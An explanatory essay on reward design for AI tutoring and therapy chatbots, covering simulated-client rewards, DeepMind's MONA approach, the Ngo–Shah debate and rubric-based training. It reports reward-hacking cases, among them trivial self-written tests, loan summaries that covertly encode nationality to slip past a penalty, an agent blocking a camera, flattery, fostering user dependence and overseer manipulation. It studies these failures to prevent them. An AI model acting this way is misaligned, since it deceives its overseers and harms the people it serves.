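Reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations, and letting an untrained model practice on that many distressed people would be reckless. Researchers therefore use language models to play the clients and report how the clients feel. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way. Each simulated user has a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, and starts the conversation with an emotion score between 0 and 100. After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel and updates the score. The dialogue lasts at most ten turns and ends early if the score reaches zero. The reward for the whole dialogue is the final score divided by 100.

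On a test with similar simulated users, the model's average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to what much larger commercial models achieved. In the best version, replies showing deep empathy became more than eight times as frequent. Praise also increased. Advice stayed rare but went from lowering users' emotion to raising it, perhaps because the model had learned when advice was welcome.

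The reward depends heavily on what the simulated user secretly wants. Of the 500 training scenarios, 66 involve a user who wants to hear that they are not at fault, and 57 involve a user who wants praise for what they did. The instructions for writing these characters make their emotion rise when a reply suits the wish and fall when it doesn't, whether or not the user really was at fault. Another 66 users want help reflecting on their own part in events, and 66 want a critical analysis of the problem, so the reward sometimes favors candor, but only with users who already want it. If a client needed to face a dog but hoped to be told she didn't have to, the reward would favor not pushing her.

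Wang and colleagues were building a supportive friend, not a therapist, and instructed the model to improve its friend's mood or become closer to them. The reward fits that purpose fairly well. In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted the reward for counseling. They argue that simulated clients usually give up their objections after a few turns, which makes any counselor look effective. Their own simulated clients have beliefs that can trigger resistance, such as expecting every challenge to end in failure. A small model picks the counselor's strategy, for example encouragement or confrontation, and a larger one writes the reply.

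Qin and colleagues reward the strategy model for both the client's mood and progress through the session. The reward rises or falls in proportion to the change in the client's emotion score, by up to 1 in either direction. Moving forward through the stages of a session, from agenda through intervention to homework, adds 0.5, or 2.5 if the emotion score is above 70. Each step that strays from the current stage subtracts 0.1.

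### A frightening step under these rules

Suppose a client with a fear of dogs has an emotion score of 60, and the session has three stages left: intervention, summary and homework. The AI counselor can begin the intervention by asking her to watch a video of a barking dog or by reassuring her that many people feel the same way. Suppose also that 20 points of emotion count as 1, and that the 2.5 replaces the 0.5.

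With a discount factor of 0, each turn is judged on its own, and the video scores lower than reassurance. The video lowers her emotion to 40, which subtracts 1, and moves the session to the intervention stage, which adds 0.5, for a total of −0.5. If the session is already at that stage, the video earns no credit for progress and scores −1. Reassurance raises her emotion to 80 and scores 1, or 0.9 if it counts as straying. The video scores higher only if the client starts in a very good mood. If her emotion falls from 95 to 75 as the intervention begins, it is still above 70, and the video scores 1.5.

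The table shows several versions of the session, each followed to the end, with a discount factor of 1. In the last three, the counselor reassures her first and enters the intervention stage while her emotion is at 80. The final column shows the result of applying Wang and colleagues' rule to the same sessions.

| Session | Client's emotion | Total under Qin and colleagues' rules | Final emotion ÷ 100 |
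|---|---|---|---|
| Video at once, client recovers | 60 → 40 → 80 | 6.5 | 0.80 |
| Reassurance only | 60 → 80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Reassurance, then talk about dogs without facing one | 60 → 80 | 8.5 | 0.80 |
| Reassurance, then video, client recovers | 60 → 80 → 60 → 80 | 8.5 | 0.80 |
| Reassurance, then video, client leaves shaken | 60 → 80 → 60 → 65 | 3.75 | 0.65 |

Counting the whole session clearly helps. The immediate video now beats endless reassurance by 6.5 to 1, because the session makes progress and a fall in emotion doesn't lower the total reward once the client recovers. As long as no single change exceeds the cap, the rewards for emotion add up to her final score minus her first. The bonus above 70 also encourages the counselor to build some comfort before asking for something hard. The paper on exposure for voices suggests that patients may find trauma therapy more acceptable when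 it starts with a stabilization phase.

But the video adds nothing to the total. A client who watches it and recovers earns the counselor 8.5, the same as one who talks about dogs without looking at one. If she leaves shaken, the total falls to 3.75, even if she can walk through a park a month later. A counselor who is at all unsure how she will react scores best by skipping the video and proceeding pleasantly through the stages. The caps also reward upsetting a client abruptly and comforting her gradually, because one sudden fall of 40 points subtracts 1 from the total, while two rises of 20 add 2.

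Qin and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 1 on sessions of up to 35 turns, so the totals in the table are relevant to their system and the turn-by-turn scores are not. Their training doesn't count anything that happens after the session. They acknowledge this, noting that real therapy depends on homework and delayed changes in behavior, and that their reward may not carry over to long-term goals.

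The example also assumes that fear lowers the emotion score. In Qin and colleagues' simulator, the score partly represents interest in the conversation, so a frightened but absorbed client might keep a high score. Human experts judged whether a client's emotion should rise, fall or stay the same, and they agreed with the simulator 74 to 81 percent of the time, depending on which language model it used.

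Tests by Qin and colleagues suggest that avoiding difficult subjects already leads to higher session ratings. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 acted as counselors for resistant clients, they turned to explanations and safe questions, and the clients stayed cooperative. Another language model, filling in the Session Rating Scale on the clients' behalf, gave GPT-5.4 9.34 and the reinforcement-trained counselor 6.18. Qin and colleagues interpret the high scores as a result of avoidance. That is plausible given the strategies these models chose, but the therapists who rated the counselors never rated GPT-5.4 working alone, so its score can't be compared with a direct human judgment. The therapists gave the reinforcement-trained counselor 3.51 out of 5 for making progress after resistance, which Qin and colleagues suggest may reflect rigid use of strategies. When GPT-5.4 wrote the replies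 for that counselor's strategies, the rating rose to 4.05.

In a longer simulation, a frightening session could lead to improvement later. *PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated courses of therapy, each lasting six to ten sessions, for training counselors. Language models fill in the Session Rating Scale there too, as well as scales for mood and symptoms. A reward at the end of such a course could favor exposure, provided the simulated client recovers from a phobia the way a real person does. Nobody has shown that simulated clients do, and Pan and colleagues note that their case reports underrepresent highly resistant clients.

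The people who write the scoring rules can also build in a penalty for discomfort. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models, which score replies in place of a human rater, on six-session courses of cognitive behavioral therapy. Each test pairs a reply from the original case with a subtly flawed one, and the reward model should prefer the original. Zhou and colleagues took the flaws from a review of what clients disliked about therapy, which included not being listened to but also unpleasant feelings during therapy and fear of the therapy process. Three licensed practitioners preferred the original reply in 86 to 94 percent of a sample, so most of the flawed replies probably are worse. But a reward model could get many of the fear examples right by marking down anything that frightens a client. To score the barking dog example correctly, it would have to take into account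 why the client is frightened and whether she had agreed to try.

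## Expert approval that looks ahead

At the end of a lesson or session, students and clients often can't tell how much it will help them later. A teacher or therapist who reads the transcript may have a better idea, because they have seen how similar lessons or sessions turned out for other people. If this expert scores each message by how much it is likely to help later, the reward can still come immediately, and the training stays myopic.

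Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In *non-myopic approval*, an overseer immediately scores an action on how useful it looks for the future, without seeing what the action led to. They had in mind future AI systems whose strategies people can't follow, not tutors. In a blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the aim as building agents whose long-term plans people can predict, even if people would fail to notice bad behavior.

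David Lindner, who worked on MONA, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2025 that RLHF is basically MONA already, because it typically trains on one response at a time. For a tutor, the proposal mostly changes who scores the responses and what question the scorer answers.

### Immediate reward plus approval

At each step, MONA trains the system to choose the action *a* that, in the current situation *s*, maximizes

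rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, such as the student's rating of a message. The second is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards do not count toward the action.

The four tutoring strategies from the earlier invented example show how the sum works. Suppose the student gives the same immediate ratings as before, and a teacher scores each strategy from 0 to 1 on whether it will help the student do such problems alone next week.

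| Strategy | Student's rating now | Teacher's approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter the student | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Tell the answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Ask a guiding question | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Foster reliance on the tutor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The guiding question now ranks first, although the training horizon is no longer than before. The teacher has to score it more than 0.4 above flattery to make up for the student's lower rating, so the developer still has to decide how much weight to give the teacher's opinion relative to the student's. Fostering reliance would rank first only if the teacher scored it above 0.9. A developer who distrusts the student's rating can also drop it and train on the teacher's approval alone.

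The approval must not depend on the observed consequences of the action. The teacher reads the conversation up to the tutor's message and scores that message before seeing the student's answer. She will see the answer when she scores the next message, but she can't change the earlier score. She can take as long as she likes. Farquhar and colleagues would even let an overseer commission a research project, though they warn that a very good predictor may foresee a high score without noticing that the system would earn it in an unwanted way.

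The MONA paper also proves a theorem about what the system has an incentive to control. It uses a diagram with arrows from each action to the situation it produces, and from each situation to its rewards and the next situation. The system has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its current action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later situation to every later reward. Under MONA, only the two current scores count, so the incentive covers those scores and the immediate situation but nothing later. A tutor trained this way has an incentive to write a message the teacher likes, but not to make the student easier to please in May.

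### Three experiments

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Farquhar and colleagues call it single-step if one action is enough, as with flattery, and multi-step if it requires several actions together. They built three small settings that encourage the multi-step kind. In the two that used a language model, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same scores and differed only in whether the score for the second action also counted toward the first.

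In one setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each on an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

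This result depends partly on how the scoring model rated the tests. Filan asked why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests, since those were correct too. Lindner thought the scoring model, despite its instructions, gave slightly higher scores to more thorough tests, and he said they hadn't tried a scorer that rated only correctness. MONA removes the reward for setting up a later trick, but a preference for good work still has to come from the overseer or from the model's existing habits.

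In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application, with a penalty for any mention of the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The MONA model scored roughly that. The ordinarily trained model scored higher without triggering the penalty. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then to base its decisions on the tone.

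The third was a simple grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. The researchers computed the approval from a policy that plays as intended. Agents that optimized one step ahead pushed in one box, while those with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with the shortest horizons failed more often, but those with somewhat longer horizons still played well without hacking.

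The loan setting also shows why the rule about consequences matters. In a variant, the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with an observed result. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the correctness of its decision as the approval. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the hacking came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed copy. A developer who scored a tutor's messages by letting a simulated student continue the lesson and take a test would probably have the same problem, because the tutor would learn whatever raises the simulated student's score, whether or not it helps a real student.

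Lindner conceded to Filan that nobody would try to build a better coding agent this way. The experiments show that the incentive can work as the theorem predicts, but they don't measure how much performance developers would lose by using MONA in practice. None of them involved teaching, so any conclusions about tutors are inferences rather than findings.

### What a teacher can reward

An expert who knows how a slow benefit comes about can approve the steps toward it before it appears. A teacher could approve an independent exercise as soon as the tutor set it, whereas the end-of-dialog reward that Macina and colleagues used came too early to reflect the exercise's benefit. She could also reward the tutor for returning to last week's fractions when the student would rather move on.

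The same goes for exposure. In the earlier turn-by-turn example, showing the client a video of a barking dog scored 1.5 points less than reassuring her. If an expert's approval favored the video by more than 1.5 points, the video would score higher overall. The expert could also withhold approval if the client hadn't agreed to the exercise or was too frightened to learn from it, which a rule that only tracks mood can't do.

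The teacher can't reward a benefit she doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had trouble learning the move, because the people giving approval wouldn't have seen its point. A tutor might also find an odd order of topics that works well for children who have failed fractions twice. If the order looks wrong to the teacher, the tutor will drop it even if the children do well with it.

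The trained policy can still outperform the expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval of each action correctly reflects how well an expert would do from there on, the policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. Lindner's everyday example was that he often recognizes a student's research proposal as excellent, though he would never have thought of it himself. A teacher may likewise recognize that a question is better than the one she would have asked.

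Some good lessons only make sense after several messages. Suppose the tutor lets a student add ½ and ⅓ to get ⅖, so that he can discover two messages later that his answer is smaller than the ½ he started with. A teacher who sees only the first message may think the tutor has missed the mistake. The tutor could explain its plan to her before she scores the message, and Farquhar and colleagues allow this. But they note that it makes single-step hacking more likely, because a persuasive explanation can raise the score of a poor message.

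A developer who trains on expert approval also has to decide what good teaching is, a decision that training on students' ratings avoids. If the experts think clear explanation works better than guided discovery, the tutor will learn to explain things rather than guide students to work them out.

### Ngo's objection and Shah's reply

In 2020, before MONA existed, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that training on far-sighted approval and training on long-run reward come to much the same thing. Suppose M(s, a) is the approval for action *a* in situation *s*, and *s′* is the situation that follows. One can always define a reward

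R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the last term is the highest approval available at the next step. A system trained over the long run on R has the same best policy as a system trained one step at a time on M.

A two-message lesson shows why. Suppose γ is 1 and the teacher gives an approval of 0.8 to opening with a guiding question and 0.2 to opening with the answer. The best second message would get an approval of 0.9 after the question and 0.3 after the answer. Under the converted reward, the question earns 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and the answer earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The second message then adds the full 0.9 or 0.3, because no later message follows it. The totals are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the teacher's approvals of the openings, so both kinds of training favor the question.

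Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the reward the best policy would go on to collect, MONA finds the policy that is best over the long run. This is reassuring only if the long-run reward is a good one. Suppose the teacher in the tutoring example forecasts perfectly, but the developer asks her to predict the student's end-of-term rating. Her approvals are then 0.3 for flattery, 0.4 for telling, 0.8 for the guiding question and 1.0 for fostering reliance. Adding these to the immediate ratings gives the same totals as the earlier column for γ = 1, so fostering reliance scores highest, at 1.5 against 1.4 for the next-best option.

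Ngo concluded that approval takes a lot of work, because the overseer has to predict what each action will lead to instead of waiting to see. He also concluded that it adds little safety, because an overseer who can predict well enough to train a capable system can also be misled by what she predicts. He imagined an AI that writes a bestseller one paragraph at a time while planning to fill it with propaganda for AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If she imagines it accurately, the propaganda may persuade her too.

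Rohin Shah, who later became the senior researcher on MONA, accepted that perfect approval and perfect reward are interchangeable and that approval requires more of the overseer. But he argued that a small error in a long-run reward can make a very bad plan score highest, whereas a small error in approval rarely does. His example was a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each move would not have approved of going in circles.

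Long-run training adds up small errors, unlike myopic training. In Oberman's model of the adviser, a dependence-building message lost 0.1 immediately, but a gain of only 0.01 per later round was enough to make it worthwhile in a long session. If an expert scored each message separately, she would have to overvalue that message by more than 0.1 before training favored it.

Ngo answered that an overseer who notices a bad action can penalize it under either kind of training. That is true, but it assumes she notices. Shah's point is strongest when a distortion is too small or too spread out for anyone to see, as Oberman's is. Ngo also thought people judge actions mostly by imagining the outcome and rating it, while Shah thought they rely mostly on habits and rules of thumb. A teacher who marks down a tutor for giving away the answer is probably doing what Shah described. Shah also assumed that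 the overseer is more capable than the system. That seems reasonable for an experienced teacher overseeing a chatbot that helps too much, but less so once the chatbot teaches better than she does.

Shah had suggested that the overseer could watch a whole sequence of actions before scoring each one. Ngo replied that the system would then gain from manipulating her during the sequence, and Shah agreed that she shouldn't wait that long if manipulation was the worry. MONA follows Ngo on this point. Its rule against scoring actions by their observed consequences removes the incentive, and in the loan variant, hacking returns without the rule.

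### When the approver is wrong

When Filan raised Ngo's bestseller example with him, Lindner agreed that the manipulative policy could be optimal but doubted that training would find it, because training changes a model gradually and the first move of a manipulative plan would have to look better to the overseer than an honest move. Filan suggested that this depends on how much the overseer foresees. She has no reason to favor a move unless she sees that it leads to a high reward, and she will disapprove if she also sees the bad way of getting that reward. The danger therefore comes from an overseer who foresees the reward but not how the model would get it. Lindner accepted this but thought such overseers would be uncommon.

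In tutoring, experts may quite often predict the result correctly but miss how the student will reach it. For example, a teacher could foresee that a student will hand in better homework all term without realizing that he will do it with the AI tutor open. Asking her whether the tutor's message will help him work *alone* next week makes this mistake less likely, because she has to consider how he does the work as well as how good it is.

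Lindner also called random errors fairly benign and expected systematic ones to cause more trouble, though he hoped people would correct a bias once somebody pointed it out. Averaging the scores of ten teachers would remove much of the random error but none of the bias they share.

MONA doesn't stop a system from flattering users or from misleading the overseer with a single message. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. If teachers like to see "What have you tried so far?", a tutor may learn to ask it of a student who has just explained what he tried. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch than a plan spread over many steps, provided each step is small enough for the overseer to judge. A teacher who scored a whole tutoring session at once would see more of the lesson,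 but she would also be more likely to miss something.

MONA also doesn't guarantee that a model won't follow a bad plan. It removes the reward for doing so, but the model may have picked up the habit in earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, where they think developers can still spot and fix most reward hacking. A tutoring developer might want it anyway, because the results of a lesson take so long to arrive.

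Teachers are too slow and expensive to score every message in thousands of training conversations, so a developer would probably train a second model to predict their approval, perhaps using one of the scales that researchers already use to code tutoring. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested learned approval in the grid game. In the data released with MONA, the agent hacked in 91.5 percent of games after ordinary training. After MONA training with ideal approval, it never hacked and played as intended in 99.9 percent of games. In Heath's best run with a learned approver, the agent never hacked but played as intended in only 11.9 percent of games.

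The lack of hacking means little here, because the agent mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath plausibly attributes this failure to too little training, since the best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The study is also a small pilot by one independent researcher. Part of the approver had learned from examples to predict hacking, an advantage that a real approver might lack. To train a tutoring approver the same way, someone would first have to label conversations in which the tutor was making a student dependent on it, and that dependence is hard to see in any single message.

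## Expert coding of tutoring and counseling moves as a reward

Experts who approve each message on their own judgment may disagree, and a developer can't easily check who is right. Psychotherapy researchers faced this problem long before AI, because a trial of a treatment means little unless the therapists delivered it. They check this with *fidelity coding*, in which trained raters score how closely and skillfully a practitioner follows a defined method. Education researchers code lessons in a similar way.

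A developer can turn these codes into a reward. Like the approval in MONA, this reward credits a move immediately, even if its benefit comes later, but here the experts have written down in advance which moves they approve of.

### How raters code a session

Raters work from a manual that defines each code, gives examples and explains how to code borderline cases. New raters practice on recordings that experienced raters have already coded, until their codes match well enough. They then code alone, but two raters code some of the same recordings so that researchers can measure their agreement. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two raters who use one code most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this. If raters agree on 80 percent of sentences and would have agreed on 60 percent by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, on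 a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some instruments code single utterances. Motivational interviewing is a style of counseling for people who are unsure about making a change, such as drinking less. Raters using the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) listen to about 20 minutes of a session and label the counselor's statements with categories such as question, reflection or persuasion. They also give a few overall ratings, including one for empathy. Classroom researchers code "talk moves" such as restating a pupil's idea or pressing for a reason.

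Raters use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) to score a whole session of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) on 11 skills, including setting an agenda, understanding the patient and assigning homework. Each skill is scored from 0 to 6. A therapist who sets no agenda gets 0 for that skill, and one whose agenda is vague gets 2. A 6 requires the therapist to agree on target problems with the patient, set priorities that suit the time available, and follow them.

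Suppose the woman who is afraid of dogs says she misses the park but can't face the video. The table shows four things her counselor might say over the next few minutes.

| Counselor's words | MITI code | CTRS skill |
|---|---|---|
| "The fear has taken something you want back." | Complex reflection | Understanding |
| "What would you do in the park if you were less afraid?" | Question | Guided discovery |
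| "Avoiding dogs keeps the fear going, so you have to face one." | Persuasion | Strategy for change |
| "Whether we start today is up to you." | Emphasizing autonomy | Collaboration |

The third sentence counts against the counselor under the MITI, because motivational interviewing avoids arguing people into a change. A CTRS rater would probably give some credit for it, because it states the usual reason for doing exposure. Both raters are applying their instruments correctly, so a developer who chooses an instrument is also choosing a method of counseling.

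The MITI manual rates counselors by ratios across the session and treats two reflections per question as good practice. A simpler reward would use MITI codes to score each message, adding a point for every reflection and subtracting one for persuasion, but a model trained on it might never ask a question.

The CTRS has the opposite difficulty because it gives one score for the whole session, and that score has to serve as the reward for every message. If the session ended after those four sentences, the counselor would score 0 for agenda and homework, but a rater couldn't trace those zeros to any one sentence. The rater has also seen how the client responded, which MONA forbids, so a model could raise its reward by steering the client toward agreeable answers.

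### Training a chatbot on the CTRS

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) used the CTRS to train a small language model as a CBT therapist. They began with 116 conversations in which language models played both therapist and patient, with five messages each. Two coauthors, both licensed CBT practitioners, rated the conversations without knowing which model had played the therapist. They also marked four kinds of unsafe behavior: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or a serious loss of daily functioning.

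Both practitioners rated the same fifth of the conversations. Their agreement on the 11 skills averaged 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. An early study of the scale with human therapists reported a reliability of 0.59, so 0.52 isn't unusually low. Agreement was highest for pacing, at 0.72, and lowest for guided discovery (helping patients reach their own conclusions), at 0.23. Huang and colleagues left guided discovery and the use of CBT techniques out of the reward because agreement on them was too low. Excluding them makes the reward less noisy, but a therapist might well consider those two skills the core of the treatment.

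During training, another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did the rating. Across the skills, the rank correlation between its scores and the practitioners' averaged 0.56. The reward for a conversation *d* was

R(d) = Σ CTRSᵢ(d)/6 − 0.1 × (number of kinds of unsafe behavior in d)

where the sum runs over the nine remaining skills. Read literally, the formula makes safety cheap. One more point on one skill adds about 0.17, which more than pays for ignoring a crisis. However, Huang and colleagues mention that a penalty of 0.2 often pushed the reward below zero early in training. That would be unlikely if they had added up the nine skills, but it fits if they averaged them. In that case ignoring a crisis would cost as much as 5.4 skill points, which is still a price the model could afford to pay.

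Huang and colleagues generated about 13,000 patient profiles from 106 originals and used them to simulate patients. The model held four conversations with each patient it met. Training then made the model more likely to produce the messages in the better-scoring conversations and less likely to produce those in the others. Every message in a conversation got the same credit.

The two practitioners then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, again without knowing which were which. The table gives their skill scores divided by 6, and the share of conversations with each kind of unsafe behavior.

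| Practitioners' rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine skills | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Asking for and using feedback | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Assigning homework | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Average rate of unsafe behavior | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Failing to address a crisis | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Failing to address loss of functioning | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Failing to address abuse | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Average skill rose from 0.9 to 3.4 on the original scale, where 3 is satisfactory. An outside clinician who rated 10 conversations of each kind also saw a large gain, from 0.19 to 0.69. But the trained model still failed to address a crisis in one conversation out of five, which would be alarming in a human therapist.

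The safety gain came from the penalty rather than from better therapy. The AI judge found an average rate of unsafe behavior of 0.38 for the untrained model, 0.43 for the model Huang and colleagues trained on skills alone, and 0.13 for the model trained with the penalty. A chatbot can apparently learn to set an agenda and ask for feedback but still miss that the patient is in danger.

Some of the improvement didn't require training. The original instructions were little more than to be a professional CBT therapist and keep messages casual and short. An automatic search for better instructions raised the AI judge's score from 0.23 to 0.49, and training raised it to 0.59. The untrained model therefore seems to have scored low largely because its instructions didn't describe what the scale rewards.

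Huang and colleagues also tested whether a therapist could raise the score just by using CBT terms. When they inserted these terms into 320 conversations without otherwise improving them, the score fell very slightly, so the simplest way to game it did not work.

The judge also rated 133 transcripts from AnnoMI, a collection of motivational interviewing sessions. The good sessions averaged 0.41 and the bad ones 0.13, so its scores can distinguish good counseling from poor. The trained chatbot scored higher than the good sessions, but this mostly shows that it was doing CBT. Motivational interviewing doesn't require agendas or homework, and even the good counselors scored only 0.16 for agendas and 0.14 for homework.

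### Rubrics for tutors and comparisons for counselors

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a math tutor on an eight-part rubric. The parts include accuracy, not giving away the answer too early, Socratic guidance (leading the student with questions), and getting students to reflect on their own reasoning. A judge model reads the whole dialog, along with the correct solution and what the simulated student knew at each point. An unfinished dialog scores zero on every part.

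PEARL's training compares eight dialogs with the same simulated student. It converts each dialog's eight part scores into standard deviations above or below the group's average for that part, then averages them. If the developer averaged the raw scores instead, the parts that vary most from one dialog to the next would dominate the result.

Training on the rubric at first lengthened the tutor's dialogs from about 7 rounds to nearly 17, probably because more questions gave the judge more guidance and reflection to reward. Chang and colleagues then added a small length penalty, which took at most about 0.015 off a score for eight extra turns but brought dialogs back to 6.9 rounds. The penalty may have had such a large effect because training compares dialogs within groups of eight. If all eight get the same score for guidance, they differ only in the penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation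 magnifies that difference. The judge's score for Socratic guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6 with the shorter dialogs, but nobody tested which length taught students more.

A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the finished tutor at 84.2 out of 100, compared with 69.1 for the model it started from. The score for avoiding early answers rose from 41.1 to 76.5, and the score for encouraging reflection rose from 37.0 to 82.6. Experienced teachers who compared dialogs without knowing which tutor produced them preferred the trained tutor in 64 percent of cases and the original in 31 percent.

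However, the judge used to train PEARL overrated it. The judge scored PEARL at 92.9 and GPT-5.1 at 91.8, while Gemini rated GPT-5.1 higher. Teachers also preferred GPT-5.1, choosing it in 52 percent of comparisons and PEARL in 38 percent. In an earlier test on 300 pairs of dialogs, the judge agreed with teachers 82 percent of the time, but only 69 percent when the two dialogs were close in quality. As a tutor improves, more of the comparisons it learns from will be close.

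In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models counsel the same 100 simulated clients. The clients followed scripts that tested particular skills at set points, for example by raising a crisis. Another model then judged which counselor did better on each of 12 skills. The researchers used comparisons because AI judges tend to give absolute scores that are too close together. They then trained a reward model on these judgments to score single replies, so a counselor could be rewarded for each one.

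Chen and colleagues trained a small model on this reward and compared it with the same model before that training on 100 new simulated clients. The trained version won 59.5 percent of the comparisons and lost 26 percent. Its win rate rose from 31 to 82 percent on empathy and from 4 to 92 percent on variety of wording. But it got worse at handling crises, following professional ethics and making suggestions.

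Chen and colleagues explain that general-purpose models tend to give direct advice and that training for counseling may reduce this, but they still consider the result effective for therapy. Their view is reasonable for everyday suggestions, but a client who mentions suicide needs direct advice. The result is worrying because the skills the judge compared included crisis handling and ethics. Training may have favored empathy over these skills because nearly every message offers a chance to sound empathetic, while a crisis comes up at only a few points in a conversation.

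AI judges also detect some harms less reliably than others. Zhou and colleagues found that reward models were better at rejecting replies in which the therapist judged or ignored the client than replies that led to loss of hope or worse problems after therapy. Such a reward model would give a developer less protection against these slower harms. Overall, the models picked the better of two replies 65 to 86 percent of the time, and picked the original counselor's reply out of five 40 to 73 percent of the time.

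### Do clients of highly rated therapists do better?

Training on expert codes makes sense only if sessions that score well on them help people, and the evidence for this from human therapists is weak. *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies and analyzed *adherence* (doing what the treatment prescribes) separately from *competence* (doing it well). The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed reliably from zero. With a correlation of 0.07, the clients of a therapist two standard deviations above average in competence would do only 0.14 standard deviations better than average.

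Results varied a lot between studies, so skill may matter in some treatments even if the averages don't show it. Competence was more strongly linked to outcome in studies of depression. The link was also stronger in studies that didn't adjust for the relationship between client and therapist, so some of what looks like skill may be a good relationship, or skill may work partly by improving the relationship.

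Research on motivational interviewing can follow the process in more detail, because raters code the client's words as well as the counselor's. In theory, a skilled counselor gets clients to voice their own reasons for changing, and this "change talk" leads them to change. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) found that counselors who used more of the recommended skills heard more change talk (r = 0.26), but change talk had no reliable relationship with what clients did later (r = 0.06). Clients who argued more against changing, however, did worse (r = −0.24).

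A larger analysis by Magill and others in 2018 used proportions instead of counts. The share of recommended skills correlated at 0.11 with the share of change talk, which correlated at 0.16 with a reduction in risky behavior. If the counselor's skill worked only through change talk, its correlation with behavior would be about 0.11 × 0.16, or 0.02. A chatbot trained on MITI codes might therefore draw out a lot of change talk without reducing clients' drinking.

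The largest study, *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning* (Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues, 2020), used a neural network to code about 90,000 text-based CBT sessions with more than 17,000 patients. Patients were more likely to improve when therapists spent more of the session on methods for change (odds ratio about 1.1), and less likely when more of the talk had nothing to do with therapy (about 0.9). An odds ratio of 1.1 would raise a patient's chance of improving from 50 percent to about 52 percent.

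Praise had a stronger association with improvement (about 1.2) than methods for change did. Praise may help, but patients who are getting better also give their therapists more to praise. If a developer weighted the codes by these figures, praise would earn the most reward, and the chatbot would soon learn to praise patients even when they had done nothing.

### What the weak links mean for training

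Therapists in trials may be too similar in skill for a link between skill and outcomes to show. Researchers select and train them, and often require a score of at least 40 out of 66 on the CTRS. Suppose the correlation between competence and outcome were 0.30 across all therapists, but competence varied only a quarter as much among those in trials. The correlation in trials would then be about 0.08, close to what Webb and colleagues found.

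This explanation is the most hopeful one for a developer. An untrained chatbot that scores 0.15 is far below any therapist a trial would employ, and raising its score to 0.57 could matter a great deal. But 40 out of 66 is 0.61, so most therapists in such trials score above the trained chatbot. If the developer kept training the chatbot to reach 0.9, most of the gain would fall in the range where higher scores have had almost no relation to whether clients get better. The developer would probably do better to require a satisfactory score and then choose between versions on other evidence.

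Therapists also adjust to their clients. A therapist may apply the techniques most carefully with clients who aren't improving and chat more casually with those who get better easily. Sessions with difficult clients then get higher scores, which weakens the correlation between scores and improvement even if the techniques help everyone. TherapyGym's training mostly avoids this distortion because it compares conversations with the same patient. But a chatbot can still learn to use the techniques on everyone, even when they don't suit the patient. Someone whose mother has just died may need the therapist to set aside the agenda, and a rater who applies the scale mechanically would give that session a lower score.

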